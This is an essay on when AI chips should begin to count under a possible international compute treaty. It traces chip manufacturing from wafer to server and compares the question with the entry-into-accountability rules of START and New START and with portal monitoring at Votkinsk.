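# When an AI Chip Should Start to Count Under a Treaty: From Wafer to Installed Server

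## How an AI chip is made, and what it means for it to start counting

An AI chip is a processor designed for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI systems. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA, the American company that leads the market. AMD, Google and Amazon design rival chips. All four companies hire other firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make their chips.

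No treaty limits AI chips today, but proposals to cap their number or track each one raise the question of when a chip should begin to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) judged the international proposals to be conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation as of April 2026. An AI chip comes into existence gradually, over the months between the first work on a silicon wafer and the day a server starts up in a data centre. In that time the future chip changes its form, its owner and often its country. A negotiator could call any of at least four objects along the way "the chip": the die, the packaged module, the board or the server.

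### From silicon disc to running server

Production begins with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines in a fabrication plant, or fab, lay thin films on the disc, print patterns on them with light and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this cycle until the wafer carries a grid of identical circuits. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* lists the steps as layering, patterning, etching and dicing. TSMC does nearly all of this work for the most advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts TSMC's share of world capacity at about 90% for the relevant generations of manufacturing process. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates how many AI chips companies make and what goes into them. Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, but NVIDIA has also started production of its Blackwell chips, the generation it launched in 2024, at TSMC's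 plants in Phoenix, Arizona. Wafer processing for these advanced chips takes months, and Epoch AI's times for each production stage start after it ends.

Each rectangle of the grid is a die. While the dies are still joined, testers touch fine probes to them and run signals through their circuits to find out which dies work. Epoch AI puts the working share at 50 to 85% for advanced processes, and the share falls as the die gets larger. The wafer is then cut, yielding dozens of usable AI dies. Testing and cutting together take one to four weeks. A bare die has all its circuitry, but a computer cannot use it in that form. A company may store finished dies in this state, as a die bank, before packaging them.

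The chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from a separate chain of factories. HBM consists of stacked memory dies and sits right beside the processor so that data can reach the processor fast enough. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. The amount per chip has grown from 80 gigabytes on NVIDIA's H100 to 288 on its B300. Packaging cannot begin until the HBM is on hand, and Epoch AI assumes that chip designers buy it ahead of time because it is scarce.

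Packaging joins the processor dies to the memory. In TSMC's process, called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), the plant places processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a layer of fine wiring, the interposer, then attaches the assembly to a base that can be mounted on a circuit board. The result is a packaged module. A Blackwell module has two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM, according to the trade publication I-Connect007 in October 2025. All of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan at that time, so wafers made in Arizona had to be shipped there for packaging. NVIDIA has arranged for two packaging firms, Amkor and SPIL, to package and test chips in Arizona, but Amkor was still building its plant in October 2025. Packaging fails much less often than wafer processing (Epoch AI gives yields of 95 to 99% for the mature version of CoWoS), but a failure is expensive because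 the dies and memory already attached are scrapped too.

Chips undergo a final test after packaging. Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing together. Adding the one to four weeks before packaging gives nine to twelve weeks from finished wafer to finished chip. Epoch AI's model uses ten weeks from finished wafer to sale, with a range of eight to fourteen, while its *FAQ* gives twelve for the same interval, so the figure is accurate only to within a few weeks. From these times, Epoch AI infers that roughly 30% of NVIDIA's unfinished chips at any moment are processor dies that have not yet entered packaging, and that the other 70% are in the packaging line or beyond it.

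The module next goes onto a board, a printed circuit that feeds it power and connects it to other parts. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, a board holds more than 18,000 components and a full rack holds 1.3 million, according to Domino Theory, a Taiwan news site. Company accounts separate modules from boards less clearly than factories do. Epoch AI includes the board and its power components in the cost of a finished accelerator (the trade's general word for an AI chip), so a "finished chip" in a company's inventory may already be on a board.

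A server is a complete computer: one or more boards with AI chips, ordinary processors to direct them, network connections and cooling. Servers slide into a rack, a cabinet that in NVIDIA's recent designs works almost as one machine. The Blackwell version holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors, according to *Business*, the part of NVIDIA's fiscal 2026 annual report that describes its products. In June 2026 NVIDIA named the electronics manufacturers Foxconn, Pegatron, Quanta, Wistron and Inventec as builders, with the work in Taiwan spread over 25 factory sites. Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Dallas are to build complete systems in the United States. NVIDIA says the supply chain for its Vera Rubin systems includes more than 350 factories in 30 countries, counting suppliers of every kind. Bruyas (2026) reported for TVBS News that a redesign had cut the time to assemble a rack from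 two hours to five minutes, though five minutes more plausibly describes one unit inside the rack. After assembly, the manufacturers run the servers under heavy load, a step known as burn-in, to expose weak parts before delivery.

The last steps are delivery, installation and power-up, usually at a cloud company's or AI developer's data centre. NVIDIA sells racks, subsystems and single modules, and many of its direct customers are server makers, integrators and distributors, so it may sell a chip well before the chip reaches anyone who intends to run it. Epoch AI leaves servers, racks and data-centre equipment out of its estimates, so there is no comparable figure for the time between sale and power-up.

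A chip can spend far longer waiting than being worked on. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that NVIDIA held about 700,000 finished H200 chips at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers whose orders depended on export approval. Epoch AI guesses that more than a third of them had been finished since the first half of that year.

### Item, event and unit

A drafter has to decide which object the parties count (the accountable item), which event makes a newly made item subject to the treaty's limits and duties (entry into accountability), and what quantity to state the limit in (the unit of account). The unit of account need not be an object.

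The number of chips in a Blackwell rack depends on what is counted. The rack holds 72 packaged modules, which contain 144 processor dies and 576 stacks of HBM. A limit of "10,000 chips" would allow 10,000 modules if "chip" means a module, but only 5,000 if it means a processor die. Choosing a different unit for the cap can solve part of this problem. Many writers on AI policy measure computing hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. A treaty could set its cap in that unit, while inspectors counted modules or servers and multiplied each type by an agreed factor. The cap would then limit the same amount of computing power even as chips improved. The parties would have to agree on a factor for every new model, and they would still need to decide when a module starts to count.

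Suppose that two treaties both count packaged modules and cap each state at 1,000,000. Under Treaty A, a module starts to count when it leaves the packaging plant after its final test. Under Treaty B, it starts to count when an operator first switches it on in a data centre. Suppose also that a state's plants finish 30,000 modules a week, about the rate that Epoch AI projected for Amazon's Trainium2 chip in early 2026, and that each module is switched on ten weeks after its final test. At any time, 30,000 × 10 = 300,000 modules have passed their final test but have not been switched on. Treaty B lets the state have these 300,000 modules on top of 1,000,000 installed ones, while Treaty A limits it to 1,000,000 finished modules in total. Treaty B also does not stop the state from storing more modules in warehouses.

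Statisticians have the same difficulty without any treaty. Epoch AI expects its figures to slightly understate Google's and Amazon's use of the supply chain because they omit the two companies' unfinished chips. It can estimate NVIDIA's and AMD's unfinished stock from their balance sheets, but outside manufacturers hold Google's and Amazon's. A treaty that relied on company records could likewise count some companies' unfinished chips and miss others', depending on whose accounts they are in.

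Entry into accountability is also distinct from notification, which is a duty to inform the other parties. Notification can come first, as when a factory declares next month's planned output. It can also be required without any limit on how many chips a state may hold, so a state could report accurately for years while its stock kept growing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry of this kind. The first step would be to define which chips qualify. Chip makers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body, and auditors would compare the entries with fab logs, customs papers and the purchases of large users.

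An accountable item does not always count toward a cap. The parties might require a serial number and a declared location for every module from the day it leaves the plant, but count only installed modules toward the cap. Modules in storage would then be accountable but outside the cap. This rule is useful when states want to know about spare parts without penalising each other for owning them, but it is risky if the spares can go into service within days.

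A finished chip may not be in use. In April 2025, new American export restrictions left NVIDIA with H20 chips that it could no longer sell, 600,000 to 700,000 of them by Epoch AI's estimate. The chips were complete and working, but nobody was running them. All of them would have counted under a treaty that starts counting at the factory exit, and none under one that starts at installation. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic arms, applied to missiles from the time they first left a production facility. Power-up is also hard to pin to a single event, because a module runs during its final test and again during burn-in, weeks before it reaches a data centre. A rule based on first use would have to specify use by whom and where.

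### Why verification depends on the number of chips

Most plans for verifying an agreement on AI focus on chips because a physical asset is easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, as Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), governments can be confident that no dangerous AI project is going on in secret if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are doing something else. The accounting is necessary because inspectors could examine every declared data centre perfectly and learn nothing about undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly says that states must check the declared uses and also establish that no one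 has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

In effect, this calculation subtracts the chips that the parties have verifiably destroyed and those under observation from all the chips ever made. The remainder could be anywhere. The total has to come from production, and any error in it carries over in full to the remainder. Public estimates are far too imprecise to rule out the projects that concern Baker and colleagues, which use thousands of chips for several months. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's chips in the first quarter of 2026 is 441,000, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000. The difference of 367,000 chips would be enough for a great many such projects. The estimate is a projection from a supplier's revenue forecast. Outsiders currently have to work this way because companies publish their sales and inventories in dollars, but inspectors with access to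 factory records would do much better.

Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres is a weaker method than tracking chips, since there are tens of thousands of data centres, few of them hold AI chips, and a state could hide AI servers among ordinary ones. Developers are also learning to train a single AI system across several sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this will reduce efficiency only slightly, in which case small sites matter as well as large ones. New chips start out in fewer than 20 fabrication facilities, by Scher and Thiergart's count. Their approach is to locate chips at some initial point and monitor them from then on. For the millions of chips already in the world, which to their knowledge nobody tracks centrally, the initial point would have to be a declaration backed by inspection. For new chips, it can be a stage of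 manufacture.

Scher and Thiergart themselves raise an objection to counting chips. If chips had secure built-in mechanisms that stopped them from working without a licence from an international regulator, the regulator might not need to know where each chip was. These mechanisms are not ready. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had them. Even then, someone would have to check that every new chip left production with the mechanism in place and intact, so inspectors would still need to know how many chips had been made. Fabs are the narrowest point in the supply chain at which to find out, but they produce wafers or dies, and a count taken there includes some that will fail a later test and never become working chips.

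## When a missile, silo, submarine or bomber began to count under START

A strategic missile, like an AI chip, is made in stages, and the negotiators of START had to agree at which stage it would begin to count. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres; submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs); the launchers for both; and heavy bombers. Seven years after the treaty entered into force, each side could have no more than 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, with 6,000 warheads. In September 1990 the United States had 2,246 such missiles and bombers and the Soviet Union had 2,500, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the American government's commentary on START.

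Paragraph 6 of Article III set the point at which each newly built arm became "subject to the limitations" of the treaty. The American analysis calls this "initial accountability". The rule differed for each kind of arm, and a further rule set when the arm counted as deployed.

| Newly built item | Came under START's limits | Counted as deployed |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM or SLBM | When it first left a production facility | When it was in a deployed launcher, or the treaty presumed that it was |
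| Silo launcher | When excavation and concrete pouring were complete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came earlier | At the same moment |
| Mobile launcher of ICBMs | When it first left a production facility for such launchers | When it arrived at a base's maintenance facility (with a small exception) or left a missile-loading facility |
| Submarine launcher | When the submarine first entered the water | At the same moment |
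| Heavy bomber | When its airframe first came out of the building where workers assembled complete airframes or converted existing ones | At the same moment, unless it was for testing, training or non-nuclear arms |

### Why the negotiators may have chosen these events

The treaty gives the events without reasons and the American analysis adds few, so most of what follows about motives is inference.

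A finished missile has to leave the plant through a known exit, where the other side can keep watch, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk. Before it is finished, it is a collection of parts inside a plant that its owner wants to keep foreigners out of. After it leaves, it can travel by road or rail to many places, and a missile for a mobile launcher may never stay anywhere that a satellite can watch.

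The parties defined "production facility" by the work done there. If the term had covered only listed plants, this rule would have been easy to evade. For most Soviet land-based missiles, the term meant any facility where workers joined the stages together and loaded the missile into its launch canister, the tube it was transported in and fired from. A missile from a secret workshop would therefore have come under the treaty when it left, though the definition did not help the other side find the workshop. As worded, the rule also did not count finished missiles until they left the plant, even if they stayed there for months.

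A silo is built in place, so it has no factory exit. It came under START once builders had finished digging the shaft and pouring the concrete for the structure. A state could have delayed this by leaving the last section of concrete unpoured and claiming for years that the silo was unfinished. The negotiators prevented this with a deadline of 12 months from the start of excavation, which the parties understood to mean when ground was first broken. Fresh digging is also presumably much easier to see from a satellite than the last load of concrete.

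Suppose that builders break ground on 1 March and finish the concrete on 1 November. The silo counts from 1 November. If they stop just short of finishing, it counts from 1 March of the next year, under the one-year deadline. A silo could therefore count before it was able to hold a missile. For a state that built slowly, an unfinished silo used up a place under its limit, but the state could avoid this by not starting a silo until it was ready to finish one.

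A submarine's launchers are tubes inside its hull, and all of them began to count on the day the submarine first went into the water. A hull longer than most buildings is hard to hide once it is outside the construction hall. At its launch, the submarine still needs a great deal of work and carries no missiles. The American analysis mentions two old submarines with 16 launchers each. A new submarine with the same number would have added 16 deployed missiles to its owner's total on the day of its launch.

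A bomber began to count when it left the building where it was assembled, whereas a missile began to count only when it left the production facility. The rules probably differed because a bomber comes out of the assembly building onto open ground, where satellites can photograph it, and may then stay at the plant for fitting out and flight tests. If the count had waited until the bomber left the plant, a visible aircraft would have gone uncounted. In the American analysis, a new bomber's accountability is "tied in all cases to the appearance of the completed airframe", so an owner could not delay the count by leaving off the engines or weapons. The nuclear cruise missiles that some bombers carried had no separate rule for when they began to count. The treaty assigned each bomber a number of warheads, and these began to count when the bomber did.

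A mobile launcher is a road vehicle or railcar with a mechanism that raises and fires a missile. Under START, its production facility was the plant where workers mounted the mechanism on the vehicle. Before that step, the vehicle might have been an ordinary heavy truck or railcar with many civilian uses, so the other side would have learned little about launchers by counting every one.

### Under the limits but not yet deployed

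A missile that had just left its plant was subject to START's limits, but it did not count toward the total of 1,600. That total covered deployed missiles, and the parties counted each one and its launcher as a single unit. A missile outside a launcher was generally "non-deployed", and different limits applied to it. It had to be at certain kinds of declared facility, such as a storage or repair facility, or in transit between them for no more than 30 days. Non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers were also capped at 250. START had no overall cap on spare missiles for silos or submarines, but a silo base could keep only two spares of each type with six sets of loading equipment, or four with two sets.

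According to the American analysis, these extra limits were meant to make it harder to reload launchers quickly after firing and to keep a state from building up a second force of missiles and launchers outside the main count. The cap of 250 was the only provision in START that required anyone to destroy ballistic missiles. A state could meet the limit of 1,600 by eliminating launchers and storing the missiles, but it had to destroy any mobile missiles above the cap.

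Suppose a state has 240 spare mobile missiles and 1,500 deployed missiles and bombers. One more mobile missile leaves its plant, and the totals become 241 and 1,500. A crew then places the missile on a new launcher at a loading facility, and when the launcher leaves, the totals become 240 and 1,501. The missile became accountable at the plant but began to count toward the main limit only at the loading facility, perhaps months later.

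Mobile launchers needed a special rule for this second step because an observer cannot easily tell whether a launcher has a missile on it. A launcher was non-deployed when it left the plant that made it, and each state could have up to 110 non-deployed launchers. Once the launcher reached the maintenance facility of a missile base, the treaty presumed that it contained a deployed missile, whether or not it did. Each base could keep two non-deployed launchers of each missile type as an exception, but the owner had to store them separately from spare missiles. If a launcher received its missile at a loading facility away from any base, the presumption began when it left that facility. Inspectors therefore needed to know where a launcher was, but not whether it was loaded.

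New silos and submarine launchers had no such second step and counted from the beginning as if each held a missile. The owner could not reduce the total later by taking missiles out. If a crew emptied a silo, the missile still counted as inside as long as the missile stayed at the base. This rule prevented the owner from claiming that a launcher was empty, and prevented the same missile from being counted twice, once as deployed and once as a spare.

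The presumption could produce odd results. If a state finished a silo for a new type of missile that had never flown, the silo had to count as containing a missile, but the parties had no agreed number of warheads for an untested type. In the American analysis, the solution was to declare that the silo held a missile of an existing type and later convert it on paper to the new one. The state's declared totals would then have included a deployed missile that had never been in the silo.

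### Which object was the missile

The exit rule works only if both sides agree on what has to go through the exit. A large missile has several stages, each with its own engine, and its owner may keep them apart until the missile is in its silo. Paragraph 3 of Article III defined the missile by how the owner handled each type. If the owner maintained, stored and transported a type in stages, the first stage counted as the missile. If the owner handled it assembled, the assembled missile counted, or the missile in its canister if the type used one.

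The word "ICBM" therefore referred to different objects in the two countries. All existing American missiles moved in stages, so an American first stage on a truck was legally a whole missile. The existing Soviet ICBMs moved in canisters, except for the SS-13, which moved in stages. Soviet submarine missiles moved assembled but without canisters. The totals were still comparable because each missile has exactly one first stage, whereas counting every stage would have counted a three-stage missile three times. A state with 100 first stages and no upper stages would have had 100 missiles under the treaty, although it could not have launched any.

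The treaty gives no reason for the parties' choice of the first stage over the second or third. The first stage lifts the whole missile off the ground, so it is usually the largest stage and the hardest to conceal. It also helps to identify the missile, because a five percent change in its diameter was enough to make a missile a "new type" under START.

START defined a production facility to match the item that counted. For a missile that moved in stages, the facility was the place where workers assembled first stages, and for one that moved whole, it was the place where they joined the stages. This left a possible loophole for missiles that moved whole, because a first stage alone did not count as a missile and a plant might have shipped first stages elsewhere for assembly. In a separate agreed statement, the parties restricted where these first stages could be, and where missiles normally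 kept in canisters could be once removed from them.

Canisters hide their contents, so START presumed that a canister held an ICBM from the time it first left the facility where it was loaded until the owner launched the missile or removed it for elimination. An owner who took the missile out for repair could not declare the canister empty. As with the empty silo, the owner accepted a less accurate count so that nobody had to open a canister to learn whether it should count.

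The rule came partly from a Soviet demand. According to the American analysis, Soviet negotiators insisted throughout the talks that the canister was an inseparable part of the missile. They made this "a fundamental principle" and based their position on it in several areas. The analysis describes the canister provisions as a compromise between this principle and the American wish for effective verification. This is one side's account, but the treaty text is consistent with it, since the Soviet Union did not have to treat missile and canister as separate items and the United States got a visible object to count.

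The presumption did not apply to canisters on static display or to those containing training models, which are dummy missiles that cannot be launched. Training models did not have to stay at declared facilities. According to the American analysis, a satellite image might therefore show a canister at an undeclared site without revealing whether it held a real missile or a dummy. The other side could take the case to the treaty's joint commission, and would expect the owner to prove that the canister held a dummy, perhaps by offering a visit. A presumption of this kind therefore depends on a good procedure for handling its exceptions.

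Missiles of the same type can carry different numbers of warheads, so the parties agreed on a number for each type, whatever any one missile actually carried. Each of up to 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although some B-52H bombers had room for 20 missiles. In the American analysis, a "warhead" under START was explicitly a unit of account and not a physical object. If a treaty assigned each model of AI chip a number of H100-equivalents, the H100-equivalent would also be a unit of account.

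### What New START changed

START expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START (the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* of April 2010), limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two governments kept the exit rule for missiles and mobile launchers, the launch rule for submarines and the airframe rule for nuclear-armed bombers. They also kept the first-stage rule and the canister presumption, which they extended to submarine missiles.

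Under New START, a new silo came under the treaty when its door was "first installed and closed". This single event on the surface replaced START's rule, which depended on two construction jobs and a deadline. START had already treated the reinstallation of a silo's door as one of the events that could complete the silo's conversion to another type of missile. The newer rule took effect later in construction and set no deadline, so a state could in principle delay the count by leaving the door open. The risk was probably small, because an open silo is visible from above and any missile that went into it would already have come under the treaty when it left its plant.

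Under New START, the parties also stopped assuming that every launcher held a missile. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that if a crew removed a missile from its launcher, both became non-deployed, and the owner had to notify the other side within five days. The parties counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of assuming a number. These changes made the totals more accurate, but each side had to provide more information and accept inspections to check it. The parties allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year.

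New START separated being subject to the treaty from using up a limit even more sharply than START did. It placed no cap on the number of non-deployed missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Missiles still became accountable when they left the factory, and from then on the owner had to report their locations and keep them at specified facilities. The cap on non-deployed launchers made spare missiles less useful, since a state with few spare launchers has little to fire them from.

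For solid-fuelled missiles, the owner had to give 48 hours' notice before each one left its production facility. According to the New START analysis, this notice helped the other side follow the movement with its own satellites. Russia also had to report when a missile from Votkinsk reached its destination. Each missile carried a unique identifier, so inspectors at a base could check it against the declared data. The date a missile left the facility was its date of entry under the treaty, and the identifier allowed that date to be matched to the missile later.

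New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had announced in February 2023 that it was suspending implementation. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States did not respond. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Counted from the treaty's expiry, those six months ended in early August.

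No treaty had replaced New START by 20 November 2026. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November for what Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda*, calls the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since the treaty expired. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it and announced no plans for arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The American president wants China to be part of any new agreement, and China wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts first. The START and New START rules on when a weapon began to count are therefore precedents that no longer bind any country.

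### Five tests of a good entry event

The rules in the two treaties suggest five tests for choosing an entry event. These tests are an inference, since neither treaty lists its criteria, and the negotiators may have reasoned differently.

The other side should be able to observe the event that starts the count. Excavation, the launch of a submarine and the appearance of an airframe all take place outdoors. A missile's exit from its plant is harder to see from above, but inspectors can watch the exit. If a missile had counted only when technicians installed its guidance system, deep inside the plant, the other side would have had to take the owner's word for it.

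The event should also be one that can be dated, which is why nearly every rule uses the word "first". A missile may go back to its plant for repair and leave again, but it leaves for the first time only once. Where an event could have more than one meaning, the parties narrowed it. Excavation began when ground was first broken, and a converted submarine began its sea trials when it first moved under its own power away from the port where it was converted.

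An entry event should be hard to bypass: the item cannot become useful without going through it, and the owner cannot postpone it at will. A submarine, for example, has to enter the water before it can be used. The owner of a silo could put off completing the concrete work, so START added a 12-month deadline. A mobile launcher could receive its missile at a loading facility as well as at a base, so the negotiators covered both. START also used a deadline to stop the other side from holding up a change by staying away. When a state converted a bomber to a category that required an inspection, the change took effect after 20 days if the other side had not inspected it.

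The event that starts the count should come early enough for other parties to respond. START defined rapid reload as reloading a silo in less than 12 hours or a mobile launcher in less than four, and it banned systems for doing this. If missiles had become accountable only when loaded, a state could have lawfully accumulated any number of spares and brought them into service before the other side could respond. Making missiles accountable when they left the factory made the spares visible much sooner. How early the event must come depends on how long the remaining steps take and how long the other parties need to react.

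Lastly, the event that starts the count should apply to an object with a fixed relation to the finished weapon. The first stage qualifies because every missile has one. Counting rocket motors that aren't installed in missiles, or chassis that might become either launchers or cranes, gives a less certain estimate of how many weapons will result.

These tests can conflict. An earlier event gives more warning, but the object is less complete at that point and more of the counted objects may never become weapons. When New START changed the event for silos from concrete to doors, it gave up some warning for a clearer date. START dealt with one such conflict without changing when a missile began to count. The solid-fuel motors for the first stages of mobile missiles were not yet missiles and had no cap, but the parties allowed them only at specified places for production, storage and testing, and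 at the plants that assembled the missiles. Once a motor had its nozzle attached, it could be only at a missile plant or a test site.

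## Monitoring the factory exit: Votkinsk and a chip plant

A missile came under START when it first left its plant, so the other side needed to know when that happened. For Soviet mobile missiles, the United States had inspectors at the plant gate. They had been living outside the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, since July 1988, more than six years before START entered into force. They were first stationed there under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

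### A permitted missile that resembled a banned one

Under a complete ban, a single new missile is a violation, so nobody has to count them. The difficulty at Votkinsk was telling a banned missile from a permitted one. Workers there had assembled three of the banned types, including the SS-20, and the Soviet Union planned to keep assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and canisters, and left the plant in similar railcars. The main difference was inside the canister, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres.

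The treaty therefore allowed each side to keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter but could not go inside. The United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so it had no plant with the same problem. For reciprocity, it offered Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987. On 2 July 1988, the first 24 American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna.

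The work at both gates was mostly measuring. At Magna, Soviet inspectors checked any vehicle carrying a missile stage, or a cargo that the Americans had declared to be over 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At Votkinsk, the Americans could weigh and measure every railcar big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile and have its canister opened. These inspections could not cover every missile that left, but the Soviets did not know in advance which ones the inspectors would choose.

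### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

The Americans built CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar, to show the length and diameter of missiles in canisters that stayed closed. Soviet negotiators had proposed such imaging in Geneva, but agreeing on the details took far longer than planned. By June 1989, a year after the treaty entered into force, the equipment had not been shipped, the buildings for it were unfinished, and Soviet officials had yet to approve its technical documents. The two governments signed a memorandum on equipment and procedures that December.

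In February 1990 the Americans declared the X-ray machine ready, but the Soviet side disagreed. Soviet officials objected to the joint operating procedures, the X-ray safety rules and the storage of the images on magnetic tape. Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, writes in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the officials also worried about what the X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel and which details of its design the images might reveal.

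A railcar carrying a missile left the plant on 1 March. The inspectors measured it and asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to keep it in a heated building in the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments talked. On 9 March, Soviet officials said they were taking the railcar away. The American commander said the Soviet side had denied his government its treaty rights, and asked for the canister to be opened. The inspectors shone their torches along the missile and counted three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25. It left without a scan. Two more missiles left that day after the inspectors examined them by hand.

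The American secretary of state formally protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, who spent five days on the technical questions and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns while keeping the machine's performance within the agreed terms. According to the Federation of American Scientists, CargoScan was in use by the end of March. The federation's history treats the episode as extremely serious, whereas Lifflander, in an opinion piece written 25 years later in praise of the treaty, stresses that the Americans called it an "ambiguity" and not a violation. The two accounts agree on the main events.

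The portal had operated for almost 21 months without its most advanced instrument. When the dispute prevented the scan, the inspectors could still identify the missile because they had the right to open its canister, so it did not leave for a base unidentified. A treaty on chips would probably need a similar fallback, because its instruments would be new and plant owners would have secrets to protect.

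### How START counted missiles at the gate

START changed the monitors' job to confirming the number and types of permitted missiles that left the plant, and that no others left with them. The inspection protocol, which the State Department publishes, calls the object they watched for an "item of continuous monitoring", meaning an ICBM for mobile launchers, or its first stage if the owner moved the missile in stages.

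Missiles for silos and submarines also became accountable when they left their plants, but no monitors were posted at the plant gates to count them. This was probably because silos and submarines are much easier to find than road vehicles, so the other side had a second chance to count the missiles. In *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility*, a post on his arms control blog, Lewis (2009) writes that the production of mobile missiles was monitored because they are hard to find by design. AI chips are more like mobile missiles, since they can go almost anywhere after they leave the plant.

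The host country had to make the plant easy to watch. It fenced the site and chose one portal, with no more than one rail line, through which any object large enough to be or contain a mobile missile had to leave. The plant could have two other road exits and four doors for staff, none of them wider than one metre. Open tunnels and canals could not cross the strip around the fence, and the host had to warn the monitors before landing an aircraft inside the fence or putting up a crane within 20 metres of the strip. The State Department's *Annex 9 Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment* lists the portal's equipment, including infrared beams and video cameras to measure passing vehicles and scales to weigh them.

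At least 30 minutes before a railcar leaving Votkinsk with one SS-25 reaches the portal, a Russian escort declares it and gives the number and type of missiles in writing. The monitors look inside the railcar, measure the canister at points the escort chooses, and read its unique identifier, but they cannot inspect it further. The State Department's *Annex 5 Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* sets out these steps and separate ones for vehicles that the host declares empty of missiles.

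When a vehicle was declared empty, the escort had to satisfy the monitors that it was, and chose how to do so. The monitors might measure the vehicle and let it go if it was too small to hold a missile. If it was large enough, they could weigh it and let it go if it was too light to be carrying one. Otherwise they looked inside, and if they found a closed container large enough to hold a missile, they repeated the process with the container. At the two ordinary road exits, monitors only checked size and sent large vehicles to the portal.

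"Large enough" meant that every dimension was at least 97% of the reference size for that country's missiles. The State Department's *Annex 12 Size Criteria to Be Used During Inspections and Continuous Monitoring* gives the Soviet reference, after a later amendment, as 17.46 metres long and 1.76 metres in diameter, which makes the thresholds about 16.9 and 1.7 metres. Most lorry trailers are shorter than 16.9 metres, so the monitors could measure nearly all ordinary traffic and let it pass without learning what was inside.

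A monitoring team had at most 30 people, plus temporary staff for building work, maintenance and handovers. START did not allow the monitors to X-ray missiles, according to DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the Pentagon agency that ran the American site. The host could choose imaging to show that a container held no missile, but the monitors could not demand it. Counting permitted missiles required less information than telling an SS-25 from an SS-20, because a canister of the right size with a new identifier was enough to add one missile to the total.

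### How the monitoring ended

INF monitoring ended at Votkinsk and Magna on 31 May 2001, when the treaty's 13 years of inspection rights ran out. START monitoring had begun in January 1995 at Votkinsk and at the plant in Pavlograd, Ukraine, that had assembled the SS-24 missile. The United States and Ukraine agreed to close the Pavlograd portal after five months.

START gave Russia the right to monitor one American plant, the Thiokol works at Promontory, Utah, which assembled the Peacekeeper missile. That right lapsed on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States notified Russia that production had stopped. From June 2001, the United States still monitored a Russian plant, but Russia had no monitors at any American plant.

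Lewis believed that Americans still staffed the Votkinsk portal in November 2009. Their right to be there lapsed when START expired the next month. New START did not renew it, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. This worried some observers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The parties relied instead on advance notice of each missile's departure and on unique identifiers. Continuous monitoring may have been harder to renew because the arrangement was one-sided.

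### What a chip plant sends out

The size of a container is of little use for monitoring the exit of a chip plant. Fabs move wafers in sealed plastic carriers that hold 25 wafers each and measure less than half a metre on each side. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI dies, which cover roughly 800 square millimetres each, so one carrier can hold about 1,500. If 50 to 85% of them work, the range Epoch AI gives for advanced processes, the carrier holds about 750 to 1,275 working dies.

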